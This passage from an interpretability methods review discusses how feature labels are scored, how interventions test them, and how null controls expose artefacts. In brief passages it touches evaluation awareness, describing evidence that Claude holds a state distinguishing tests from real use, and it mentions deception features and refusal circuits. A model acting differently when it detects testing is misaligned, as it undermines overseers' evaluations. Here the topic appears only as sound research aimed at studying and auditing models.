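Twenty random inactive passages are a weak check on precision. With the proportions of the worked example, there is a 53% chance that the label fits none of the twenty, and the test then could not show that the label is too broad. EleutherAI acknowledged the problem and suggested taking counterexamples from features with similar directions.

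### Confident labels that fail

Top-activating examples can't reveal that a label is too broad, because none of the 3,100 mistaken tokens can be among them. They show only how much of the feature's strongest activity the label covers, which is a form of recall. According to *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), most studies in which people rate labels measure only this kind of recall.

Bills and colleagues combined five passages with top activations and five random ones. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, explain why this helps so little. Imagine a neuron that is active only on "2000" but has the label "years 2000 and 2001". If a share $s$ of random texts mentions 2001, the probability that at least one of the five random texts does is

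$$1 - (1-s)^5 \approx 5s$$

For a year that appears in one text in a thousand, the figure is about 0.5%. The label would nearly always get a perfect score even though it is wrong about one of its two years.

Huang and colleagues tested 300 labels drawn at random from those that had scored at least 0.8. To check whether each neuron is active on text that its label covers, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the label and write a sentence around each. They also searched a large body of text for passages that activate the neuron, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the label fits them. They checked the data by hand and found more than 95% of the sentences valid. On average, precision was 0.64, recall 0.50 and F1 0.56, while labels paired with random neurons had an F1 of zero. A neuron labelled "days of the week" was inactive on "Thursday", and one labelled as responding to four-digit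 years was active on 1959 but inactive on 2003. Among these 300 labels, the original score was almost uncorrelated with F1 (−0.1).

This test is stricter than the one the labels had passed. OpenAI claimed only that labels scoring above 0.8 account for most of a neuron's strongest activity, whereas Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero. Huang and colleagues also gave rare and common phrases equal weight, so their figure does not measure precision on ordinary text. But someone who reads the label "days of the week" will expect the neuron to be active on the word "Thursday", and the published score did not show that it wasn't.

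### Testing the scoring formulas

There are many ways to score a label, and researchers need to know which ones detect wrong labels. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, showed that nearly all existing methods compare the same two lists: how active the unit is on each input, and whether the label fits that input. The methods differ in the formula they use to compare the lists, who decides whether the label fits, and which inputs they use.

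This let them test 18 scoring formulas with two manipulations, both starting from the correct concept for a unit. In one, they randomly removed half of the inputs marked as fitting the concept, which imitates a label that is too narrow. In the other, they doubled the number of marked inputs by adding random ones, which imitates a label that is too broad. A sound formula should give a lower score in both cases. They ran the tests on image and language models and counted the units whose score fell by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1.

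| Formula | Score fell when the label was too narrow | Score fell when the label was too broad |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% |
| Correlation, half of the inputs with top activations | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| Correlation, all inputs drawn at random | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |

Only five formulas passed, among them F1 and ordinary correlation. The usual reason for failure was rarity. If a unit is active on a share $p$ of the inputs, doubling the inputs that a perfect label fits lowers F1 from 1 to 0.67 however rare the unit is, but it lowers balanced accuracy by only

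$$\frac{p}{2(1-p)}$$

For a feature active on one token in a thousand, the drop is 0.0005. SAE training is designed to make features activate rarely, so balanced accuracy is particularly unsuitable for them.

The two rows for correlation and the worked example both show that the choice of inputs matters as much as the formula. If the label is treated as predicting 1 where it fits and 0 elsewhere, and the feature's activity is also reduced to 1 or 0, their correlation in the example is 0.44 over all 100,000 tokens and 0.87 in the balanced sample. The second figure is above the 0.8 threshold that OpenAI used to pick out its best labels.

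Oikarinen and colleagues also scored right and wrong labels for units with a known function, such as the output neurons of an image classifier. Of the scoring formulas they tested, ordinary correlation was best at ranking the right labels above the wrong ones, at 0.88 out of 1. That figure fell to 0.66 when half the inputs were chosen for their top activations. They consider passing their tests necessary but not sufficient for a formula to be reliable.

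### The same sentence in another script

Even a sound formula scores a label only on the kind of text used to compute the score, and English is by far the most common language on the web. A label such as "political leaders" mentions no language, so a reader will assume that it applies in any language the model understands. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested this assumption with 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. Serbian is useful because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and software can convert one into the other without changing a word. Karne also had paraphrases of each sentence, which native speakers checked and corrected.

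Karne studied Google's Gemma-3-27B, using feature labels from Neuronpedia that Claude Sonnet had written. Karne selected features that were active on both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it, and kept those whose labels described content instead of spelling or language. Karne counted a miss if such a feature was inactive on another version of the same sentence.

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin letters | Serbian, Cyrillic letters |
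|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the features missed Serbian about four times as often as reworded English. For example, the feature labelled "political leaders" was inactive on the Cyrillic version of a sentence about the Chinese leader Hu advising developing countries, but active on the other versions. The difference between Serbian's two scripts was within the margin of error at layer 16 but clear at layer 53, where Cyrillic had 1.35 times as many misses as Latin. The ratios were almost the same with labels written by a Google model.

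The comparison with English overstates the difference somewhat, because Karne selected features that were active on English and Russian. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts is unaffected, because neither was used in the selection. Karne also recorded only the last token of each sentence, so a feature that was active only earlier in the Serbian version counted as a miss. A related feature may also have been active in its place. Serbian makes up roughly 0.2% of web pages and Russian 6 to 7%, which may explain the pattern, but the study did not test this. The cause matters less to an auditor than the fact that the label doesn't show where it stops working, which could also be true of the label on a deception feature.

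### One label for many features

A label can also predict a feature's activity well without identifying the feature, because several features can have the same label. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) calls this *descriptive collision*. McCann reanalysed the labels that experts had written by hand for 722 features from two small models. The experts used only 235 different labels, and 82% of the features shared theirs with at least one other. They labelled 101 features "plural nouns". Some of their notes mention differences that the label leaves out, such as "algebra contexts" or "multiple languages".

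To measure how much a label narrows down the choice, let $N$ be the number of features and $n_a$ the number with label $a$. The information that labels give about which feature is meant is

$$I = \log_2 N - \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\log_2 n_a$$

Identifying one feature out of 722 takes 9.5 bits of information. These labels provide 6.65 bits, and the remaining 2.85 are equivalent to choosing among about seven features.

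The figures probably exaggerate the problem for dictionaries in general. Nearly all of the most common labels in this collection concern the number or gender of nouns, pronouns and verbs, so the features are not a random sample. There may also be good reason for a network to represent the same concept in several layers, and more than half of the repeated labels occur in at least two layers. However, experts with full access to the data wrote these labels, and McCann expects machine-written labels to repeat more often, but has not measured this.

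Detection cannot reveal a collision, because it compares passages that activate a feature with random text. The label "plural nouns" might pass that test for all 101 features. McCann proposes comparing each feature with the features whose activity is most similar. A judge rates how well the label fits two passages, one that activates only the target feature and one that activates only its neighbour. The score is the share of pairs in which the target's passage gets the higher rating, so a label that fits both features equally well would score about 0.5. McCann has not run this test, but Ronge and colleagues did something similar with their five coffee features, and only two of the five labels picked out the right feature.

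McCann's easier remedy, which needs no new data, is to divide a label's detection score by the number of features that share the label. But it counts only labels with identical wording, so labeling one feature "plural nouns" and another "nouns in the plural" would avoid the penalty without making the labels more informative.

### Scores that a rule can earn without the label

A high score on the tests described so far may not come from the label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that the layout of the test passages can reveal the answers. The main data are 1,001 stored fuzzing tests of 500 random GPT-2 Small features on Neuronpedia. Each active passage is 17 tokens long, and in 91.3% of them the strongest activation is on the middle token. The marks in active passages therefore nearly always include the middle token, while those in inactive passages almost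 never do. Chen wrote a rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked and ignores both the label and the text. Its balanced accuracy was 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the labels.

Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the software and had to infer which version had placed them. If the marks in inactive passages had been at random positions, the rule would have reached only 0.880, which is not clearly better than the language models. A second rule, which only counts the marks and so doesn't depend on their positions, reached 0.969 because inactive passages have more marks on average.

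OpenAI's 2023 data have a similar weakness. The files list each neuron's five top-activating passages first. On a sample of 400 neurons, a rule that predicts activity throughout those five passages and nowhere else had an average correlation of 0.227, while GPT-4's simulations scored 0.160. GPT-4 was not shown the order of the passages, so it could not have used this rule. The comparison shows that little of the score requires knowing which tokens activate the neuron.

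It is less certain whether the judges used such clues. They mostly answered correctly when the middle-token clue pointed to the wrong answer, but there were only 16 such cases for each judge. Chen also tested whether the clue changes which features look best, using criteria fixed in advance. The judge for this test was Jev, a commercial model that chooses among stated answers. Jev ranked 49 features similarly on the stored passages and on newly cut ones (a rank correlation of 0.73), so the test did not show that the clue had distorted the order. The average score fell from 0.478 on the stored passages to 0.331 on the new ones, but the new passages were also longer and included more random text.

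Chen recommends reporting every score next to the best score that a rule can get without the label, and next to the score for labels shuffled among features. With windows cut at random, so that the strongest activation could be anywhere, Jev scored 0.331 with the right labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones. For an open model with 8 billion parameters, the figures were 0.194 and 0.019. Labels therefore do carry information that judges can use. For fuzzing, Chen proves that no rule based only on the marks can have a balanced accuracy above

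$$\frac{1}{2}(1 + D)$$

where $D$ is 0 if the marks in active and inactive passages follow the same distribution and 1 if the two distributions never overlap. Drawing both sets of marks from one distribution would reduce every such rule to guessing, but Chen has not yet built a test that way. Comparisons of this kind belong to a wider family of controls, and some scores fail a harsher one by coming out similar for networks with random weights.

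### Whether the test is circular

Someone could object that this way of testing is circular, because a language model writes a label from passages in some body of text, and the same model or a similar one then tests the label on more passages from the same source. For example, Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 both to label features of image models and to judge the labels in *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*. Sometimes the passages overlap too. Chen found that in a current open-source labelling program, the labelling model had already seen 10 of the 50 test passages for every feature.

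The language model judging a label only predicts whether the feature is active, and those predictions are checked against recorded activations. A label therefore can't score well just because the judge agrees with the model that wrote it. But the two models can share an unusual understanding of a word. Suppose both take "deception" to include honest mistakes, and the feature is active on false statements of every kind. The label will score well, but a person who reads it will expect the feature to be active on a narrower set of statements. A high score shows that the label helps this judge predict the feature, but the label may not help a person predict it as well.

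One way to check for this is to score labels already known to be correct. Meissen and colleagues did so with artificial pictures of faces that came with a list of attributes, such as glasses and hats. On samples with equal numbers of active and inactive images, the correct labels had an F1 of 88.2% and the machine-written ones 85.2%. The higher score for the correct labels is reassuring, but people easily agree on what glasses are, so the result is only weak evidence about words like "deception".

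Testing a label on held-out data, meaning passages that weren't used to write it, prevents it from succeeding just because it fits a few memorable passages. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a strict version that divides 1,200 sequences into three parts, one to train the SAE, one to choose a concept for each feature, and one to test that choice. All three parts come from the same source, so if the word "coffin" never appears in that source, no division of the data will reveal that a "coffee" feature is active on that word.

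To test whether a label names the right property, researchers need *hard negatives*, which are passages that resemble the active ones but lack that property. In their survey, Lamsiyah and colleagues count a label as weakly supported if it rests only on selected active examples, moderately supported if it predicts activity on unseen passages, both active and inactive, and more strongly supported if it also correctly predicts inactivity on hard negatives and separates the feature from similar ones. The right negatives are hard to think of. A language model asked for near misses to "coffee" will probably write about tea, but the label may fail elsewhere. Oikarinen and colleagues add that passages written to fit a label represent only part of what it covers, which favours labels that are too narrow. Karne's design depends less on imagination, because converting Serbian from one script to the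 other doesn't require guessing where the label will fail.

Researchers can also fool themselves by trying several tests and keeping the one that works. Writing down the prediction beforehand prevents this. *HiPACE* (2026), a study of feature absorption, reports that a measure fixed in advance gave a correlation of 0.41 in the opposite direction to the prediction. The number of features in each group caused this result. The study then developed a better measure on one part of the data and fixed it before scoring the rest.

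Researchers can test a fixed prediction without fixing the number of passages in advance. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026) explains a suitable kind of test, which uses *e-values*. An e-value is a non-negative number calculated from data, with an expected value of at most 1 if the hypothesis being tested is true. Large e-values are therefore unlikely under that hypothesis, and researchers can multiply the e-values of independent observations as new data arrive.

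To apply this to a label, let the hypothesis be that the feature is active on at most half of the passages the label fits. A researcher starts with 1 and draws such passages at random. She multiplies by 1.6 each time the feature is active and by 0.4 each time it is not. If the feature is active exactly half the time, the average multiplier is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1.6) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.4) = 1$$

and if it is active less often, the average is lower. The probability that the running product ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, so she may check after every passage and stop when it does. Seven active passages in a row are enough, since $1.6^7 \approx 27$. With one inactive passage among them, she needs ten. An ordinary significance test would give too many false alarms if she checked it repeatedly in this way. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) cites a method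 by Amir Asiaee that extends tests with this property to causal claims about networks.

Testing every label in a dictionary requires a stricter threshold than testing one. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) points out that the usual scores do not limit the share of false discoveries when researchers examine thousands of features. If all 16,384 labels in a dictionary were worthless, a test with a 5% error rate could still pass about 800 of them. To keep the probability of even one false pass below 5%, the researcher would have to raise the threshold from 20 to about 328,000, and each label would then need 28 active passages in a row instead of seven.

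## Testing the label by intervention

A label can predict a feature's activity on new text even if the feature doesn't affect what the model writes. To support a claim about the feature's role, researchers have to change its activity inside the model and observe the output. If the label is right, it should help them predict how the output will change.

### Ablation, patching and steering

Suppose a researcher wants to test the label "Texas" in a model that answers questions about American geography. *Ablation* removes the feature. If the activation is $\mathbf{h}$ and the feature has coefficient $f$ and direction $\mathbf{d}$, she replaces the activation with

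$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - f\,\mathbf{d}$$

and lets the later layers run on the result. The model's answers about Texas should get worse, and its answers about Ohio should not. Some researchers substitute the feature's average value instead of removing it entirely.

*Activation patching* copies all or part of an activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another. She could take the feature's coefficient from a question about Houston and insert it into the same question about Cleveland, which should move the answer towards the one for Texas. *Steering* adds the direction with a chosen strength $\alpha$:

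$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\mathbf{d}$$

The model should then bring up Texas in text that has nothing to do with it.

These predictions assume that the label is right and that the model uses the feature on the tested prompts. If a prediction fails, the researcher does not yet know which assumption was wrong.

### What each kind of evidence supports

In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort claims about networks using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between questions about association, intervention and counterfactuals. Their example is a model's refusal to answer harmful requests.

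| Evidence | Question | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Do certain activations go together with refusal? | Someone can predict refusal from this layer. | This layer computes refusal. |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Changes here affect refusal under the tested conditions. | This is the only refusal mechanism, or the effect extends to new kinds of attack. |
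| Counterfactual | On one prompt where the model complied, would a given change have made it refuse? | The change would have caused refusal on that run. | The same change works on other prompts. |

A label's score on new text is observational evidence, however high it is. For example, an earlier layer might detect weapons and then both activate the feature under study and make the model refuse. The feature would predict refusal very well without contributing to it, and only an intervention could show this.

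A researcher can run the same prompt with and without an edit and compare the results, whereas a doctor cannot both treat and not treat the same patient. So Joshi and colleagues seem too pessimistic about single runs when they consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. As they point out, the researcher still has to decide what to hold fixed. Freezing the model's attention may produce different results from letting it change in response to the edit.

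A component can change the output without being necessary for it. Suppose two features have coefficients $a = b = 1$ and the output is $\max(a, b)$. Ablating either one leaves the output at 1, so neither is necessary, but steering $a$ up to 3 raises the output to 3. Someone who only ablated $a$ would conclude that it is irrelevant, while someone who only steered it might conclude that it is the mechanism.

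In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues found that readers could take roughly half of them to mean more than the evidence supported. The count depends on how strongly one reads verbs such as "encodes". The researchers blame the field's unsettled vocabulary rather than unreliable results.

### The Dallas case

One of the best-known interventions uses a question with an unstated intermediate step. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The model might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled its capital, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

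To find out, they used a substitute for the model. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes it in detail. To build it, they trained a *cross-layer transcoder*, a relative of the SAE that imitates the output of the model's feed-forward layers instead of rebuilding its activations. The version for Haiku has 30 million features. The substitute copies the model's attention on each prompt, and an error term makes up for whatever the features fail to reproduce.

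An *attribution graph* shows how the substitute's features affect one another on a particular prompt. The strength of the link from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight that connects them. A computer program removes the less important parts of the graph. Researchers then label the remaining features and put those with similar roles into groups by hand.

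In the Dallas graph, a "Dallas" group activates a "Texas" group. The "Texas" group and a "capital" group together promote a "say Austin" group. The graph also contains a shortcut from Dallas to Austin, so the two-step explanation and the shortcut explanation are both partly right.

After they had settled on the labels and groups, Lindsey and colleagues intervened in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the "Dallas" group, activity in the "Texas" group fell, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" group, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

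In one test, the researchers replaced Dallas with Oakland in the prompt and found a "California" group of features. They then went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the "Texas" group and activated the "California" group, and the model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked for places other than American states, though some required a stronger intervention.

The original model's answers, "Austin" before the edit and "Sacramento" after it, are recorded facts. The features and the links between them are parts of the substitute model, and the researchers interpreted the features when they named and grouped them. The edit also relies on the substitute model, whose features determine which directions the researchers add to the original model.

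Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the test is still partly independent of the substitute. If the substitute misrepresented the computation, it would tend to predict effects that the original model did not show, and the researchers would then have seen an answer other than "Sacramento". If they had made the swap only in the substitute, and not in the original model, they would have learned only about the substitute.

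That protection matters because the substitute is imperfect. For an 18-layer research model, Ameisen and colleagues found that the best transcoder without the error term predicted the same next token as the original model on half of the test prompts. With the error term, the two models responded similarly to edits one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but their responses diverged more over further layers.

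Some apparent confirmations follow almost automatically from the experimental setup. Ameisen and colleagues freeze attention during these experiments, so suppressing a feature almost has to reduce the activity of any feature it directly excites. The drop in the "Texas" group when "Dallas" is suppressed is therefore weak evidence. The effects on later steps and the final answer are a real test, and Lindsey and colleagues rely most on the answer.

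Lindsey and colleagues present the Dallas case as a success, but it is not typical of the method's results. They estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Rival labels with the same effects

The answer "Sacramento" is good evidence that the edited features influence which capital the model names. It supports the label "Texas", but it also fits a label such as "places governed from Austin". Repeating the swap with a question about the state's largest city would help distinguish the two labels. The answer should change from Houston to Los Angeles if the features represent the states, but remain Houston if they only help select a capital.

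Suppose a feature is active on remarks such as "Lovely, another delay", and one researcher labels it "sarcasm" while another labels it "unhappiness". The researchers give the model remarks about a train journey and ask it whether the speaker was pleased.

| Remark and intervention | Prediction from "sarcasm" | Prediction from "unhappiness" |
|---|---|---|
| "The train was lovely", feature amplified | Not pleased | Not pleased |
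| "Lovely, another delay", feature removed | Pleased | Pleased |
| "The train was awful", feature removed | Not pleased, as before | Less clearly displeased |
| "The train was awful", feature amplified | Pleased, because the remark now seems ironic | Even less pleased |

Both labels predict the results in the first two rows, so a researcher who ran only those tests could report two successful interventions for either label. Removing the feature from a plain complaint distinguishes the labels. Amplifying it on the same complaint might distinguish them even more clearly, but people seldom use "awful" ironically, so the model may not reverse the word's meaning.

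Even if the result favours "unhappiness", the feature might simply make the model answer "no". The researchers can check by asking the model whether the speaker was annoyed. An unhappiness feature should push the answer towards "yes", while a feature for saying "no" should still push it towards "no".

Šekrst and Geld find the same ambiguity in evidence that a model believes it is being tested. Steering Claude towards or away from awareness of being tested, and making the test prompts more realistic, changed a text readout of its activations in the expected direction. But a state that tracked how artificial a prompt looked, or whether it was formatted like a benchmark, would have changed in the same way. The experiments support the claim that some state distinguishes tests from ordinary use, but they do not show that this state is a belief.

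Different directions can also have the same effect. For a small push, the change in the model's output scores is approximately

$$\Delta\mathbf{o} \approx \alpha\,J\,\mathbf{v}$$

where $\mathbf{v}$ is the steering vector and $J$ is a table of how sensitive each output score is to each number in the activation. If some vector $\mathbf{v}_0$ satisfies $J\mathbf{v}_0 = 0$, then $\mathbf{v}$ and $\mathbf{v} + \mathbf{v}_0$ produce the same change. For example, if the output depends only on the first of two numbers, steering with (3, 0) and with (3, 4) has identical effects, although the directions are 53 degrees apart.

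Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, use this argument to deny that behaviour can identify a unique direction for a trait such as politeness or truthfulness. They tested five traits in a Llama model and a Qwen model. Adding random perpendicular vectors to the steering vector changed the measured trait by an average of 0.12 and 0.13 standard deviations, and differences below 0.2 are conventionally considered negligible. They also compared steering vectors from two extraction methods. One pair pointed in largely opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.54, yet their effects differed by only 0.19 standard deviations.

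These experiments are less convincing than the algebra. The random vectors had a length of 1, so if the steering vector was much longer, adding them barely changed it. Two vectors that both did almost nothing would also pass the test, which is a concern when nearly opposite vectors seem to have the same effect. $J$ differs between prompts, so a vector with no effect on one prompt may affect another. Testing more varied prompts can therefore rule out some of the alternatives.

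Joshi and colleagues conclude only that successful steering with a direction shows the researcher has found a way to control the behaviour. To show that the model itself represents the concept with that direction, she would need further evidence, for example that steering also works on other kinds of text and does not change unrelated behaviour.

### Pushing the model outside its normal range

Interventions often have to be large to have a clear effect. Ameisen and colleagues report that setting a feature to zero often did not change the model's answer meaningfully, so they set it to a negative multiple of its original value. When they added a feature that was not active on a prompt, they often made it much stronger than it usually is. They describe their choice of strengths as somewhat ad hoc.

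Their transcoder, like a standard SAE, never gives a feature a negative coefficient on ordinary text. Setting a feature to a negative value may therefore put the model in a state that no prompt would produce, and its behavior in that state is weaker evidence about its behavior in normal use. Similarly, if strongly amplifying a feature labeled "sarcasm" makes every answer incoherent, that is little evidence about whether the feature represents sarcasm.

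Ameisen and colleagues suspect that they need exaggerated edits because their features capture only part of each mechanism. A normal-sized edit would leave the rest working as before, while an exaggerated one would compensate for the missing part. This is plausible for the Dallas swap, since the model gave a specific and sensible answer instead of breaking down. But the model could also have given that answer if the direction plays a small part in ordinary use and controls the output only when magnified. Testing the effect at several strengths, including some within the feature's usual range, would help distinguish these explanations.

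Specific answers can mislead too. On the sum 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues suppressed Haiku's features for a number ending in 6, and the model answered 98 instead of 95. It looked as if the model had added 9 to itself to get the last digit. If so, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have made it add 6 to itself and answer 92, but it answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues advise readers not to give the first result much weight.

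### Features that detect a concept and features the model uses

Researchers usually find features by looking for activity that goes with a behaviour, and then try to change the behaviour through those features. This can fail in a very simple network. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers that are always equal, $(x, x)$, and the output depends only on the second. The first number predicts the output perfectly, but changing it has no effect on the output.

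In October 2026, *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* compared the two kinds of evidence in four language models, each with an SAE at one layer. The eleven tasks included naming capitals, giving antonyms and simple addition. For an intervention that changes the activation $\mathbf{h}$ by $\Delta(\mathbf{h})$, the study defines the *attribution* as

$$\alpha(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(\mathbf{h})^{\top}\,\nabla F(\mathbf{h})\right]$$

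Here $F$ is the log-probability of the correct answer, rescaled within each task, and its gradient $\nabla F$ measures how sensitive $F$ is to each number in the activation. Computing the gradient takes one backward pass per prompt. The study compared this estimate with one from a linear probe, which relies only on how the feature's activity and the answer's log-probability vary together across prompts.

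| Model | Attribution as a share of the probe's estimate (median) | Ablations where the gradient predicted the right direction | Ablations where the probe predicted the right direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.6% | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.2% | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.8% | 93% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 97% | 35% |

The first column of percentages is for steering, and the other two are for ablations that had some effect. The probe's estimates of steering effects were typically more than twenty times too large by this standard. In small steering experiments, the measured effects matched the attribution almost exactly.

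The probe scored low on direction partly because it read only the last token of each prompt. It therefore predicted no change for a feature that was active only on earlier tokens, and the study counted a prediction of zero as wrong. In GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, about a third of the selected ablations had a noticeable attribution but a probe prediction close to zero. Averaging over positions mostly fixed this problem, but the probes still overestimated the effects overall.

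In one example, Gemma-2-9B completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. A discovery method had selected 39 features for the task. Removing its top-ranked feature barely changed the probability, even though this edit was four times as large as removing the feature ranked 23rd. Removing the 23rd raised the probability to 0.403, so that feature had been suppressing the right answer. This example was chosen after the overall results were known, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

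A broader comparison tested how often each score identified the feature with the largest steering effect among those the discovery method had selected. Across 28 combinations of model and task, the attribution identified it 16 times, the discovery score three times and the probe once. When the study selected sets of up to ten features per task, the sets chosen by attribution had larger effects than those chosen by correlation in every case, but they had larger effects than the discovery method's own sets in only three of the four models.

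Gradient attributions are reliable only for modest edits. When a feature was set to five times its highest observed activity, the measured effect differed from the attribution by more than half for most of the features tested.

Agreement between methods can't replace an intervention either. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, trained a small neural network to predict the sentiment of film reviews from SAE features in GPT-2 Small. They used three methods to rank the features by importance. The rankings correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, but only at 0.20 to 0.28 with the measured size of the steering effects. None of the methods reliably predicted whether a feature would push GPT-2 towards "wonderful" or "awful".

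This result is compatible with the success of gradients in the larger study. Xie and Al-Moubayed applied their methods to the small classifier they had trained, while the larger study calculated gradients of the language model's own output. Three methods can agree about which features matter to the classifier even if GPT-2 uses different ones.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew where the sentiment came from. When they added a phrase with a clear sentiment, the methods ranked a feature whose activity had changed above an unchanged one about 79% of the time. When they deleted the only emotional word in a sentence, the methods did so 52% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

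## Running controls that could expose an artefact

Xie and Al-Moubayed could grade their methods because they had put the sentiment into the sentences themselves. In a *null control*, researchers instead run the method where they know the structure they are looking for is absent, and check whether it still finds something. If a method finds a "deception" feature as often in untrained networks as in trained ones, finding one is not evidence that a network has learned to represent deception. A null control therefore estimates how likely a reading would be if the claim were false, which researchers would otherwise have to guess.

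### The dead salmon

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found places in the salmon's brain whose signal predicted the emotional situations. The analysis tested many small volumes of tissue separately and did not correct for the number of tests, so some volumes passed by chance. Worthless feature labels can pass in the same way when researchers test a whole dictionary of features.

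Méloux and colleagues (2025) illustrate the same problem in AI research with a small example in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. They replaced all the learned weights of BERT, an early language model, with random numbers and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. Some components of the activations correlated with whether the review was positive, at the usual 5% threshold. These correlations were weak, and correcting for the number of tests would probably remove them. But a probe trained on the same activations predicted sentiment better than chance, and such a correction does not help when a random network gives a large effect.

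Interpretability researchers had used randomised networks as a control before. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps, which are heat maps of the pixels that matter most to an image classifier's decision. When they randomised the classifier's weights, some maps still looked plausible. Someone who sees a map outlining a bird may conclude that the network has recognised the bird, when the method may only be tracing edges in the picture.

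### Explanations as estimates

Méloux and colleagues argue that an explanation of a network is an estimate from limited data and should come with a statement of its uncertainty. In their framework, researchers first choose which questions the explanation has to answer, which explanations to allow, and how to measure error. The error of an explanation $e$ is then

$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q\sim\mu}\left[D\big(q(\mathfrak{C}),\,S_e(q)\big)\right]$$

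where $\mu$ is the distribution of questions, $q(\mathfrak{C})$ is the network's actual answer to question $q$, $S_e(q)$ is the answer that the explanation implies, and $D$ measures the gap between them. For a feature label, the questions could be how active the feature is on various passages, and the allowed explanations could be short English phrases. If even the best phrase has a large error, no short phrase describes the feature well. If several phrases tie for the smallest error, as the three labels for cancelled flights did on the ten passages, researchers should report all of them.

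Explanations of a mechanism can also fit the data equally well. Suppose units A and B in a network both copy a yes/no input, and the output is "yes" if either unit is on. "The answer travels through A" and "the answer travels through B" both predict every ordinary output correctly, and neither is simpler. Forcing A on when the input is "no" changes the output to "yes", which the explanation through B does not predict. Forcing B on likewise refutes the explanation through A, so only an explanation that includes both units fits all the results. Adding tests can only reduce the number of explanations that fit perfectly.

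To test an explanation against a null, they apply the same method to $B$ randomised networks and count how many score at least as well as the real one:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{randomised networks with } T_{\text{null}} \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}$$

$T$ is the score, such as a probe's accuracy. With 20 randomised networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so 20 can be enough to pass the usual 5% threshold.

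Méloux and colleagues ran the test with 100 randomised networks. Probes for sentiment did much better than guessing at every layer of trained BERT, but their results were not distinguishable from those on the randomised copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech did better on the trained model than on the copies only in the middle layers. In Pythia 160M, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The randomised copies kept the trained *embeddings*, the vectors that the model assigns to tokens before the first layer. Probes on those vectors alone accounted for about 45% of the variance in the coordinates, and probes after the random layers accounted for about 38%. Probes on the last layers of the trained model did clearly better than those on the random layers, so the trained layers had learned something about geography that the embeddings did not provide.

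Despite the sentiment result, BERT may have learned something about sentiment. The gap between the trained and randomised networks grew towards the later layers, and a more sensitive test might have detected it.

### Which null to choose

Randomising every weight is only one option. Méloux and colleagues list several others, and each destroys something different:

| Null | What it destroys | What a better score than the null supports |
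|---|---|---|
| Shuffled answers in the test data | The link between the texts and the property | The readout is related to the property. |
| All weights random | Everything the network learned | The result depends on training. |
| Random layers, trained embeddings | What the layers learned | The layers add something to the embeddings. |
| Partly trained network | What the network learned later | The result depends on later training. |
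| Randomly rotated activations | The particular directions the network uses | The result depends on those directions. |

A null control is useful only if the method being tested is sensitive to the structure the control removes. For example, a linear probe can learn to undo a rotation, so it would score the same on the original and rotated activations whether or not the network uses particular directions.

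### Labels from networks that learned nothing

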